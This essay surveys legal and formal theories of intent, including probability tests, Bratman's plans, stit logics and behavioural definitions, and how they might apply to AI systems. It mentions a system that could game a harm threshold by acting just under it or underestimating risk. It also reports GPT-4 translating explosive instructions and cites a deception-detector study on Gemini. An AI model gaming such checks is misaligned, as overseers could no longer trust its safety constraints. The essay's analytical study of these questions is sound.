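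The Model Penal Code avoids this argument by classing near-certain foresight as knowledge rather than purpose, so an American prosecutor need not claim that the bomber intended to kill. The distinction also lets legislators require purpose for offences where the purpose makes the conduct wrong. Spoofing, which Ashton discusses, means placing orders on a financial market with the intent to cancel them, so as to mislead other traders. A program that makes genuine offers to buy and sell may cancel 99% of its orders because prices keep moving. If near-certain foresight counted as intent, every one of those orders would meet the definition's requirement of intent to cancel. Ashton later wrote that a high cancellation rate does not settle whether a trading program is spoofing.

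The broader definition works better for other wrongs. Ashton reports the view that indirect intent is enough for deceit in civil law, so a liar is liable if he knows his victim will almost certainly act on the lie. It would be strange to excuse him because he had no particular wish for the victim to believe it.

### Requirements for a definition that fits software

Ashton adopts the broad view and tries to make it precise enough for software. He first drew up twelve requirements for a definition of intent and later reduced them to seven:

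1. The agent foresees that its action can cause the result.
2. A directly intended result has to be foreseeable, but it need not be likely.
3. The agent's own beliefs about causes and likelihoods are the ones that matter.
4. Whether the agent intended a result does not depend on whether it succeeded.
5. An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the necessary means.
6. An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it does not want, if the side effect is extremely likely.
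7. An agent can intend the future results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Two of the five he dropped, awareness of the result and freedom to act otherwise, reappear as conditions in his later definition of direct intent.

Under the third and fourth requirements, the owner's intent depends on what he believed when he planted the bomb, so it is the same in three of Ashton's variations on the plane case. In the first, the owner knows the bomb might not go off. In the second, it fails and the police arrest him. In the third, the police have sold him a fake bomb that he believes might explode.

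The second and sixth requirements are harder to combine. If the owner uses a bomb that will probably fail, he still directly intends to collect the insurance. But probably no one will die, so a simple rule about near-certain side effects would imply that he does not intend the deaths.

### Two probability tests

Ashton solves this by giving indirect intent two tests, either of which is enough. Call them the action test and the success test. If a is the action, X the side effect, Y a result that the agent directly intends and C a threshold between 0 and 1, they are:

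- Action test: P(X, given a) > C
- Success test: P(X, given a and Y) > C

The probabilities are the agent's own estimates. The action test resembles the *Woollin* direction and the Code's definition of knowledge. The success test comes from the Law Commission's draft clause, under which a person intends a result if he knows it would occur "in the ordinary course of events" if he achieved his purpose. The commission published this wording in 1993, five years before *Woollin*, although Ashton presents it as a later refinement of the *Woollin* direction. The clause is still a draft.

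His example is the bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, which is still worth more to the fraudster than going shopping (1.2 against 1). The results for the deaths are:

- Action test: P(deaths, given bombing) = 0.015
- Success test: P(deaths and payment, given bombing) / P(payment, given bombing) = 0.015 / 0.015 = 1

The deaths fail the action test at any sensible threshold, but they pass the success test at every threshold below 1. Under *Woollin* and the Model Penal Code, the owner could say that he thought the passengers would almost certainly survive. The success test removes this defence because the passengers die in every case where he gets his money.

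The success test uses the probability of the deaths if we learn that the insurer has paid, from which we can infer that the bomb went off. The guarantee test for direct intent instead sets the payment by intervention. The bomb still has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the probability of the deaths is again 0.015.

Although it may seem harsh to treat a 1.5% risk of killing people as an intent to kill them, there seems to be a good reason to treat the bomber differently from someone who takes the same risk to save money. Suppose another owner skips an engine repair, which leaves a 1.5% chance of a crash that kills everyone. His saving is certain, so the deaths have a probability of 0.015 on both tests, and a lawyer would call him reckless at most. He can hope for a safe flight, while the bomber has to hope for an explosion that he knows will kill everyone aboard.

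The same problem can arise with software. Ashton later imagined a recommendation algorithm that tries to get users "hyper-engaged". If it hooks only one user in a thousand, but nearly everyone it hooks becomes distressed, then any single recommendation is very unlikely to cause distress. Distress is still almost certain when the algorithm succeeds, so on Ashton's definition the algorithm indirectly intends it.

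Ashton points out that neither test refers to the agent's utilities, which should make indirect intent easier to prove. But his definition applies only if the agent directly intends something, and the formal theory he builds on uses utilities to establish direct intent. The owner who plants the bomb in a panic, against his better judgement, intends nothing under the 2018 definition, so under Ashton's extension of it he cannot indirectly intend the deaths, even if they are certain. A court could avoid this result by accepting other evidence that the owner had some aim, or by applying the action test without asking about aims, as the Code does for knowledge.

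### What else passes the tests

The fraudster who places a bomb certainly does not go shopping, so not going shopping passes both tests and counts as indirectly intended. Ashton admits that this is slightly strange but thinks it unimportant. He also lists the explosion and the bomb's presence as indirectly intended, although his rule excludes them if they are directly intended as means.

One reply is to restrict indirect intent to harms. Criminal lawyers do this in effect, because they only ask whether someone intended a result that appears in the definition of an offence, and missing a shopping trip does not. But we would then have to decide what is harmful before we could say what an agent intended, and people may disagree about what is harmful. A second reply is to accept the odd result, as Sidgwick presumably would have. A third is to replace the word "intent". "He knowingly missed his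 shopping trip" is ordinary English, which suggests that the tests describe knowledge quite well and that the oddity comes from calling it intent.

A more serious problem is that the inequalities do not require the action to make any difference. If the model includes a variable for the sun rising the next day, that event has a probability of 1 whether or not the owner plants the bomb, so it passes both tests. Ashton's verbal definition rules out the sunrise because it requires the action, or its intended result, to cause the side effect. In the formal version, only the words "side effect" rule it out, and a program that applied the inequalities literally would count the sunrise as indirectly intended.

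### A threshold without a number

No court has said what C should be. Judges and law reformers have used the phrases "virtually certain", "practically certain" and "little short of overwhelming". In 1980 the Criminal Law Revision Committee, which advised the British government, rejected a test of high probability because it thought the results would be too uncertain. Ashton requires only that C be between 0 and 1, so his formula by itself would allow a threshold of 1%.

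The value of the threshold C does not matter in the plane case, because the success test gives a probability of exactly 1. If an explosion instead had a 0.9 probability of killing everyone aboard, the owner would indirectly intend their deaths when C is 0.85 but not when it is 0.95. The description of the harm can matter as much as the threshold. If each of 100 passengers has an independent 5% chance of dying, no particular passenger is likely to die, but the chance that at least one will is 99.4%.

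A vague threshold is arguably tolerable in court, where jurors already apply "beyond reasonable doubt" to one defendant at a time without putting a number on it. But a programmer who wants software to reject actions that meet the definition has to choose a number, and a system that maximises profit under that constraint may choose actions that fall just below it. Because the test uses the agent's own forecasts, a system could also pass by underestimating how likely the harm is. Ashton thinks algorithms could conceivably exploit misjudged likelihoods in this way. He notes that courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, and something similar might be necessary for software.

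### The surgeon who foresees a death

Ward and colleagues discuss a robotic surgeon that removes brain tumours. One patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die during it. Suppose the chance of surviving the operation is 2%. The patient's death then has a probability of 0.98 on the action test, so with a threshold of 0.95 the surgeon indirectly intends to kill the patient it is trying to save. The probability is 0 on the success test, because the operation succeeds only if the patient survives.

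The narrower view does not have this problem. Ward and colleagues explain that withholding surgery would be no more attractive if the patient were guaranteed to die without it. The death is not a reason for operating, so the surgeon does not intend it.

Ashton's formal definition handles the surgeon's case by not letting the same variable be both directly and indirectly intended. The surgeon aims for the patient to live, so the patient's death does not count as indirectly intended. Ashton later stated this as an exception for an agent that is aiming at the opposite result. The exception goes back to the legal scholar J. C. Smith, who gave the example of a father throwing his child from a burning house. In Ashton's version, the father knows that the child will be badly hurt but would otherwise die in the fire. Ashton's wording does not clearly cover the father, because he is trying to prevent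 the child's death, while the opposite of the injury he foresees is the child being unhurt.

Some exception is necessary, because the probabilities can be the same for the surgeon and for a very callous person. Imagine a plane owner who does not care whether his passengers live or die. He fits the plane with a device that has a 2% chance of ruining the engines before take-off, in which case nobody is hurt and the insurer pays him 100. Otherwise the plane crashes in a way that his policy does not cover, and everyone dies. The gamble is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 to him and shopping is worth 1, so he takes the gamble. The deaths have a probability of 0.98 on the action test and 0 on the success test, exactly as for the surgeon, so dropping the action test would clear both of them. The Law Commission's clause would also clear the owner, because nobody would die if he achieved his purpose.

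The two cases differ in what would have happened otherwise. Surgery lowers the chance of death from 100% to 98%, while the device raises it from 0 to 98%. If a side effect counted as intended only when the action made it more likely, the owner would still intend the death, but the surgeon would not, and the sunrise would no longer count as intended. The father would not intend the harm either if we treat "death or serious injury" as one kind of harm, as the *Woollin* direction does, since his child will suffer one or the other anyway.

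Ashton uses a similar comparison in his first definition of direct intent, under which an agent aims at a foreseeable result if some alternative action would have been less likely to cause it. On its own, this condition is far too broad. Anyone who drives to work could foreseeably hit a pedestrian and would be less likely to if he stayed at home, so under this condition he directly intends to hit one. Ashton later replaced the condition, but it is much less of a problem when the harm must also be nearly certain.

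Even then, the comparison fails when someone else would have done the same harm. If an accomplice is waiting to bomb the plane, the assassin's bomb makes the deaths no more likely, so he would not count as intending them. We could instead require the act to be an actual cause of the harm, as his bomb is. But an operation that kills the patient is also an actual cause of death, so the surgeon would again count as intending it.

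It may be better to leave the surgeon to rules outside the definition of intent, as Ashton also suggests. Two such rules are the doctrine of double effect and the defence of necessity. The doctrine of double effect can permit a harm that someone foresees but does not aim at, if the good result is important enough. English judges have applied it to doctors since the 1957 trial of John Bodkin Adams, when the judge accepted that a doctor who gives drugs solely to relieve pain does not commit murder, even if they may shorten the patient's life. On this approach, the surgeon can indirectly intend the death, or the injury that any operation involves, and still not be to blame. This suits a court, which can consider the justification separately, but a program that simply rejected every action with an indirectly intended harm would rule out all surgery.

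### A small risk taken many times

Ashton remarks in his discussion of recklessness that automation can make at least one bad outcome very likely even if each action is very safe. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming someone each time it acts, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one harm in n actions is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
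|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If we apply the action test to each action separately, the system never comes close to indirectly intending a harm, but a harm is almost certain if we apply the test to the policy of acting 100,000 times. Ashton's definitions allow either reading, because they refer to "actions" and let a result follow from a sequence of them. His requirement of commitment doesn't settle which reading is right, because a program that will not change after its release is committed to all its future actions, yet each of them still carries a risk of only 1 in 10,000.

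Judging each action separately can give absurd results. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 bottles of medicine, knowing that one in 10,000 contains a fatal dose, so he expects to kill about ten people. He could truthfully say that each sale would almost certainly leave the customer unharmed, but that would be a poor defence, since he made one decision to sell them all.

Judging the whole policy also has the awkward consequence that the managers of a national ambulance service indirectly intend a death, although the service saves far more people than it kills. They know that if it runs for long enough, one of its vehicles will almost certainly kill someone. As with the surgeon, we would then need a separate argument that the harm is justified. If we instead called the managers' conduct risk-taking, we could ask about justification directly, because recklessness under the Code requires an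 unjustifiable risk.

The policy reading also depends on how the work is divided. If ten companies each performed 10,000 of the actions, each would have a 63.2% chance of causing at least one harm, so with a 95% threshold none of them would indirectly intend harm, while a single company performing all the actions would. The public faces the same risk in both cases, and a company could avoid being judged to indirectly intend harm by splitting itself up.

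It also matters whether the harms are independent, especially for software, where many copies may share the same fault. Suppose a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes it harm someone every time it acts, and is otherwise safe. The expected number of harms over 100,000 actions is still ten, but the chance of at least one harm is now only 0.01%, so even the policy as a whole fails the action test.

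Comparing the system with an alternative does not help much if we look only at the chance of at least one harm. Suppose a company replaces the system with one that has a risk of 1 in 5,000 per action. The expected number of harms in 100,000 actions doubles from 10 to 20, but the chance of at least one can hardly rise because it was already 99.995%. Comparing the expected numbers would show how much worse the new system is.

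The most defensible rule is to judge foresight by the decision the agent made. In Ward and colleagues' model, an agent chooses a whole policy, so an agent that knows how often it will act has decided about all 100,000 cases. A copy of a program that handles one request has decided only about that request and may know nothing about the others. If a company releases the program knowing the risk and the number of requests, its managers can foresee about ten harms, even though no copy of the program foresees any as likely.

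## The view that intention is commitment to a plan

A crime like the plane owner's usually takes several decisions. He may insure the plane on Monday, buy explosives on Wednesday and plant the bomb on Friday, but he already intends something on Monday. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory around such cases in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, intending something means having settled on it as part of a plan. A strong desire is not enough, because the owner could want the money for years without committing to getting it.

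The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such plans are partial. On Monday the owner may not have chosen a flight or a type of bomb, and he fills in these details later. His intention has three roles in his thinking. It gives him the problem of how to collect the insurance. It rules out options that conflict with it, such as selling the plane on Thursday. It also guides his efforts once he starts. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in lecture slides on software agents, describe this last role as tracking whether an intention has succeeded and being inclined to try again if it has not.

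### The two bombers

Bratman applied these roles to a pair of wartime bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's will to fight. The strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, and the explosion kills the same civilians, who are next door. Both bombers want to win the war and are certain that the civilians will die.

| Role of an intention | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
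|---|---|---|
| Poses a problem of means | Works out how to kill the civilians, for instance by finding out when they will be there | Works out how to hit the factory |
| Rules out conflicting options | Rejects a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the civilians | Can order the troop movement and still carry out his plan |
| Guides effort | Sends a second raid if the civilians survive | Sends a second raid if the factory survives |

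The deaths play all three roles for the terror bomber and none for the strategic bomber. The strategic bomber may still plan around them, for example by preparing a public statement because he expects an outcry. But he treats the deaths as a fact about the future that he has to deal with, and does not look for ways to bring them about.

Bratman's tests separate the two plane owners in the same way as the guarantee test. If the passengers all had parachutes, the assassin would need a new plan and the fraudster would not. The two approaches disagree about the owner who plants his bomb in a panic, against his better judgement. He intends nothing under the 2018 definition, but under Bratman's tests he intends to collect the insurance, because he chose the bomb as a means of getting the money and will file a claim afterwards.

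Impulsive acts are harder for Bratman's view to explain. Stephen Woollin, who threw his baby son in a fit of temper, does not seem to have been carrying out a plan. The encyclopedia raises the question of why every intentional action must involve an intention if intentions are plans. One response, which it associates with Bratman's later work, is that some intentional actions do not involve one. That may be right as philosophy, but a court that defined intent only by the three tests would have trouble finding intent in many violent crimes.

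Bratman also argues that a person can reasonably attempt two things while knowing that he cannot achieve both. Suppose a general sends raids against two towns, knowing that the enemy will surrender as soon as one is destroyed and that he will then recall the other raid. He cannot consistently plan to destroy both towns. Bratman would say that the general intends to try to destroy each town, and "endeavours" to do so, without strictly intending to destroy either. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies the states that resemble intention. For assigning responsibility, treating the general's endeavour as direct intent is safer, because he steers his bombers towards both towns and hopes to kill the people in one of them.

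### Goals that persist

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), gave analyses of Bratman's three roles in a formal logic, by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. As Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, explains, they did not add a basic symbol for intention. They constructed it from belief, goals and time, in four steps:

1. An agent has a goal that p if p holds in every future it has chosen. It chooses from the futures that are consistent with its beliefs.
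2. It has an achievement goal if it believes that p is false now and has the goal that p will be true later.
3. The goal is persistent if the agent keeps it until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.
4. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it, in the belief at the time that it was about to do it.

The fourth step excludes accidents. In another version of persistence, the agent may also drop a goal when the reason for it disappears. The fraudster could then abandon his plan if he learned that an aunt had paid his debts. Without this addition, he would have to keep trying until he had the money or thought it impossible to get. Rao and Georgeff call this stricter kind of commitment fanatical in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*.

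Steps 1 and 2 alone would make the fraudster aim at the passengers' deaths, because he believes that they die in every future in which he is paid, and so in every future he has chosen. The third step is supposed to prevent this. The usual illustration is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. If she learns on the way to the dentist that she can have an anaesthetic, her chosen futures no longer include the pain, although she has neither suffered it nor come to think it impossible. Her goal of being in pain was therefore not persistent, whereas her goal of having the tooth filled was.

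But what if she never learns about the anaesthetic? Let p be the insurance payment and q the deaths, and suppose the fraudster believes from Monday until the cheque arrives that he will be paid only if the passengers die. The definition then applies to the deaths as follows:

- Throughout the week he has the goal that p will be true later, and he believes that p requires q, so he also has the goal that q will be true later.
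- On Monday he believes that q is false, because everyone is still alive.
- He keeps the goal of being paid until he believes the bomb has worked and the money is his. By then he also believes that the passengers are dead, so he has not dropped the goal of their deaths too early.

The deaths therefore satisfy every condition for a persistent goal. The fourth step does not exclude them either, because the bomber believes when he plants the bomb that he is about to kill the passengers. In this logic, an agent can believe that a side effect will follow without intending it, but only if the agent's beliefs change at the right time or it gives up on the end while the side effect is still possible.

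This is a poor basis for judging him. Two fraudsters might have the same beliefs and values on Monday. On Thursday one of them hears that the airline has issued parachutes, and he goes ahead with the bombing anyway. He had no persistent goal of killing anyone, while the other man did, even though they differ only in what one of them heard on Thursday. The obvious repair is to ask what each man would do if he heard the news. Both fraudsters would carry on with the bombing, unlike the assassin. But with this change, aims are separated from side effects by a counterfactual question much like the guarantee test, rather than by persistence.

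Creel reports other faults identified by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. For example, an agent cannot intend to repeat an action it has just completed, because a persistent goal requires it to believe that the goal has not yet been achieved. A terror bomber returning from one raid could not intend an identical one. Creel revised the definitions to address Singh's criticisms and tested the new versions on a small rule-based program. Engineers had already found the original theory useful in industrial robotics and in software for teams of agents.

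### Outcomes that are true together

Cohen and Levesque represent what an agent wants as a set of possible futures, so two descriptions that are true in exactly the same futures cannot differ as goals. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that such descriptions can differ as intentions. A logic is hyperintensional if it can treat two sentences differently even when they are true in all the same possible situations.

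One of their examples is a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He accepts the treatment, intending to have a 50% chance of keeping his teeth. He does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, although he knows the two descriptions are equivalent. The same problem arises with the robotic surgeon whose patient has a 2% chance of surviving an operation. If a logic treated equivalent descriptions as interchangeable, a surgeon who intends to give the patient a 2% chance of life would also intend a 98% chance of death.

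Khaitovich and Özgün build on Beddor and Goldstein's theory, in which an agent's intentions depend on the practical question it is trying to answer. The theory represents this question as a division of the possible situations into separate answers. Khaitovich and Özgün object, using the example of a railway clerk who has 48 tickets, one for each hourly train from each of two platforms. A customer asks for the ticket with the service number (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but he is thinking only about the number. If the 48 tickets are the possible answers, "a ticket from platform 2" is a group of 24 of them and "a ticket for 13:00" is a group of two. Both count as partial answers to his question, so the theory implies that he intends the customer to leave from that platform at that time.

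The new logic treats decision problems as basic objects and lists which outcomes help to solve which problems. An agent intends an outcome if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome holds in every situation in which the agent's intention succeeds.
- The outcome is at least a partial solution to the problem the agent is working on.

The proof that an agent can intend only one of two equivalent outcomes uses a model with a single possible situation, and the example of the two bombers fits it well. In that situation the factory is destroyed and the civilians are dead, so each outcome is true exactly when the other is. Problem a is how to stop the enemy making shells, problem b is how to terrify the population, and problem c combines the two. Destroying the factory helps to solve a and c, while killing the civilians helps to solve b and c.

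| Problem the bomber is working on | Intends to destroy the factory | Intends to kill the civilians |
|---|---|---|
| a (stop production) | Yes | No |
| b (terrify the population) | No | Yes |
| c (both) | Yes | Yes |

Unlike Cohen and Levesque's logic, this logic gives the right answer about the strategic bomber however long he has been certain of the deaths. It also keeps some inferences that seem sound. An agent never intends both an outcome and its opposite, and if it intends each of two outcomes, it intends them together. An agent that intends an outcome also intends anything that necessarily follows from it, provided that the consequence also bears on the agent's problem.

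That last principle implies that a bomber can come to intend civilian deaths by considering whether to spare the civilians. In this logic, an outcome bears on a decision problem exactly when its opposite does, because both concern the same choice. Suppose the strategic bomber spends a week considering whether to spare the civilians, then reluctantly bombs the factory. If their survival was part of his decision problem, so were their deaths, and since the deaths follow from what he intends, he intends them too. A bomber who never considered the civilians would not intend their deaths. Khaitovich and Özgün could reply that if a bomber cannot hit the factory without killing the civilians, he has no separate control over their deaths, so the deaths are not part of his problem. They do use control to explain why intention fails to spread in their examples. But they leave a formal account of control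 to future work, so for now the modeller has to decide what each agent's problem contains.

The same difficulty arises for the fraudster who values the deaths at −20. He includes them in his sum, so in one sense he has considered them, but he is not trying to cause them. His utilities don't show which of these facts determines his decision problem.

### Knowing what one does

Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, starts from criminal law, where *mens rea* means a guilty state of mind. Stit logics, named for "sees to it that", describe an action by what it guarantees. In simplified notation, [a]φ means that agent a's choice guarantees that φ will be true in the next state, whatever anyone else does. Kφ means that the agent knows that φ, so K[a]φ means that the agent knowingly sees to it that φ.

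The order of the symbols matters. A man who sits next to a stranger on a train and gives him a fatal disease sees to it that the stranger is infected, but if he does not know he is ill, he does not do so knowingly. Broersen says that people do far more things unknowingly than knowingly, even when they only send an email.

He then adds a symbol for breaking a rule and defines several kinds of obligation, which differ in what counts as breaking them. The table applies four of his conditions to three owners who plant a bomb on a full plane, with φ meaning that everyone aboard survives. One owner has a perfect bomb and knows that the plane is full. Another knows this too, but his bomb has a 50% chance of detonating. The last has a perfect bomb and wrongly thinks the plane is empty.

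| Kind of fault | Condition for a violation | Perfect bomb | 50% bomb | Thinks plane empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Not [a]φ: he does not guarantee survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessly | Not K[a]φ: he does not knowingly guarantee survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In between | K not [a]φ: he knows that he is not guaranteeing survival | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowingly | K[a] not φ: he knowingly guarantees that not everyone survives | Yes | No | No |

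Broersen found the in-between kind by working through the formulas, and he takes it as evidence that the legal categories could be finer. His category of recklessness is so broad that it includes every airline that lets a plane take off, since no airline can guarantee that everyone will survive a flight. The *Model Penal Code* avoids this by requiring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

The knowing category is too narrow for the opposite reason. It requires the agent to guarantee the result, so the result must happen in every case the agent considers possible. If the owner knows that his bomb has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, he does not knowingly kill anyone, although a lawyer would call the deaths practically certain. Adding probabilities would help, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) takes the logic in that direction. It works with beliefs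 and expected utility, and its models assign a numerical utility to each possible history.

In Broersen's basic logic, an agent knowingly sees to a result exactly when it knows that the result will be true in the next state. Someone who knows that the sun is about to rise therefore knowingly makes it rise. Ashton's inequalities for indirect intent had the same fault. Broersen's stricter notion of deliberate action requires the agent to know that the result was not already settled. This excludes the sunrise, but it also excludes the deaths caused by an assassin whose accomplice was certain to kill the passengers if he did not, which is less desirable.

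The fraudster and the assassin get the same result on every line of the table if they use the same bomb. Broersen leaves out the Code's highest grade, purpose, because his logic has no symbols for goals or intentions. It can therefore express that an owner knowingly killed his passengers, but not that he did so without aiming at their deaths. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, added operators for belief and intention. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, uses a language with knowledge and intention to formalise Broersen's distinction between causal, informational and motivational responsibility. With both kinds of operator, the fraudster's state of mind takes one short formula, in which I stands for "intends":

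K[a]deaths and not I(deaths)

A lawyer could call this either "knowledge" or "indirect intent" without changing the formula. A software designer could record what a system foresaw separately from what it was pursuing, and let courts and legislators decide which matters for a given offence.

### What decision theory could borrow

Treating intention as commitment across several decisions would solve a problem with the definitions based on causal models. Under those definitions, the owner with two identical planes counts as intending nothing if bombing the other plane is among the alternatives. If the choice is divided into stages, as in Bratman's partial plans, the owner first decides whether to bomb a plane or go shopping. At that stage he intends to get the payment, just as he would with one plane. Later he picks one of the planes, and the tie between them does not change what he intended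 earlier. This solution works only for agents that really decide in stages, not for a program that compares all three options at once.

It is better to model a plan as a filter than as a bonus added to the value of the planned action. The owner does not compare every option again each morning, but when he does, the plan adds nothing to their values. Bratman warns against treating intentions as extra reasons, which is what a bonus would do. Suppose that by Friday a better offer has raised the value of the owner's day off to 85, while bombing is still worth 80. A bonus of 10 for sticking to the plan would raise bombing to 90 and make it the rational choice merely because he had already decided on it.

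Decision theory can also represent the choice of whether to reconsider a plan. Suppose an owner plans to bomb an empty plane, but there is a probability r that passengers have boarded since he made the plan. Bombing an empty plane has a utility of 100 for him, bombing a full one has a utility of −50 because he would hate to kill the passengers, and going shopping has a utility of 1. Checking the cabin reduces his utility by 2. If he checks and finds passengers, he goes shopping, which is 51 better for him than bombing the plane. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if 51r is greater than 2, which means that r must be above about 3.9%. If r is 1%, he bombs the plane without checking. He may be reckless in taking a small risk of killing everyone aboard, but he does not foresee the deaths as near-certain.

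The original fraudster has even less reason to check. He would bomb the plane whether it was full or empty, so the information would not change his decision. If he thinks there is an even chance that people are aboard, he will not look, and he can later say truthfully that he did not know. A rule based only on knowledge would therefore favour the man who cares less about the passengers. To avoid this, a formal account would have to make responsibility depend on why an agent did not reconsider, as well as on what it knew when it acted.

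### Systems that store no plan

These logics describe agents in terms that may not correspond to anything inside a trained AI system. Khaitovich and Özgün take as given the situations in which an agent's intention succeeds and the problem it is working on. Cohen and Levesque derive intention from other concepts, but they take their agents' beliefs and goals as given. A neural network learns by adjusting many numerical weights, none of which is labelled as storing a goal. An engineer could write a logical model of the network and prove that the modelled agent intends something, but the proof would not show that the model described the network accurately. Creel acknowledges a similar difficulty even for conventional software, because possible worlds do not correspond to any particular program design.

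Some software does store plans. Creel describes the Procedural Reasoning System, which represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately and was first applied to detecting faults on the Space Shuttle. Developers also build agents around language models that write out a list of steps before acting, although whether such written reasoning can be trusted is a separate question.

If a plan is explicit and actually controls what a program does, its stopping conditions are good evidence of the program's aims. Rodenhäuser's *Intentions in Interaction* represents each step of a plan by what must be true beforehand, what the step changes and when the agent may stop. In one example, a woman intends to shout until a rescue team finds her. An investigator could read directly from the code that a program written for the fraudster would stop when the insurer paid, while one written for the assassin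 would stop when the passengers were dead.

For other systems, the defender of Bratman's view can appeal to the three roles. Creel quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that we can legitimately ascribe an intention to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Suppose a trained system keeps finding new ways to kill the passengers after each attempt fails, and rejects cheaper and more profitable plans only when they would leave the passengers alive. An observer would then know about the system what Bratman's tests reveal about the terror bomber, even if nobody could find a plan in the system's weights.

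## The view that intent is a pattern in behaviour

An investigator who cannot find a plan or a set of utilities inside a trained system can still change its surroundings and watch what it does. Suppose a program plants bombs on insured planes, and the investigator arranges for the insurer to pay whether or not a plane explodes. If the program stops planting bombs, it was probably planting them for the money. Several research groups have built definitions or measures of intent from behaviour alone.

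Ward and colleagues start from what they call a policy oracle, a function that gives the policy an agent would adopt after each possible intervention on its environment. Write Γ for this function, M for the causal model of the environment and π for the policy that the agent follows when nobody intervenes, so that π = Γ(M). The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set Y for which

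Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with the variables in Y fixed as under π, in the chosen settings)

and no smaller set of variables or settings would change its policy. In their subjective definition, a comparison of expected utilities does the work that the change of policy does here. M also describes the world as it is, whereas the subjective definition uses the agent's own beliefs.

An observer could apply this to the fraudster without knowing that he values the money at 100 and the deaths at −20. The observer only needs to see that he stays at home when the payment is guaranteed but not when the deaths are.

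### When behaviour and utility agree

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that meets two conditions. After every intervention, it must choose a policy with the highest expected utility. It must also depart from a baseline policy only when it gains by doing so.

The condition about the baseline deals with ties between policies. The recommendation algorithm earns 1 whenever its user watches. If the user were certain to watch, every policy would earn 1, so the subjective definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch. But an algorithm with nothing to gain by changing may keep serving addictive material, and then the behavioural test fails to detect this intent. The proof avoids this by assuming that the agent returns to its baseline once it has no reason to leave it. A trained system may well not do so, because training puts little pressure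 on habits that don't reduce reward.

The definitions can also disagree about agents that choose badly, and here the behavioural one sometimes fits ordinary judgement better. On the subjective definition, the owner who bombs his plane in a panic intends nothing. But if a promise of payment would calm him down and keep him at home, his conduct depends on the payment, so he behaviourally intends it. Most people would also say that he intends it.

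The drawback is that the definition covers many systems. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is cold, and leaves it off when the sun has warmed the room, behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth. They suggest that the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intent to it.

### Demonstrations on a game player and on GPT-4

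In 2024 Ward and colleagues applied the definition to trained systems, beginning with experiments that others had run on CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids enemies and collects a coin. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues had tested an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end, even when the coin was directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues interpret this as showing that the agent never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so on their interpretation it did intend to get the coin.

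Checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin is infeasible, so the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Perception might also explain the result. An agent that had learned to recognise coins only beside the end wall would run past all the others, even if its goal was to collect coins.

The demonstrations used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues treated the prompt as the model's environment and a change to the prompt as an intervention. They counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence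 that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention.

The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued if the user mentioned an apple instead. In a harder version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then switched to bananas once the user had said "monkey". The same test therefore detected an intended means as well as an intended end.

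In the last demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it stopped helping once the user claimed to have that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, in which case it taught the user unintentionally, much as the nervous nephew ran over his uncle. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the name changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case it may have taught the user intentionally.

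A control prompt that named the explosive without saying that the user knew how to make it would have helped. If GPT-4 refused that request too, its refusal would have nothing to do with what the user already knew, and the mechanical verdict would be unsupported. But the control would not show which of the two readings is right, since under both readings the name causes the refusal.

This difficulty also appears in tests on models newer than GPT-4. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and usually stopped only when they presented convincing evidence against it or used prompts close to a jailbreak. They conclude that the instruction seemed to change what Gemini believed. Telling it to "pretend" to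 be Qwen did not have the same effect.

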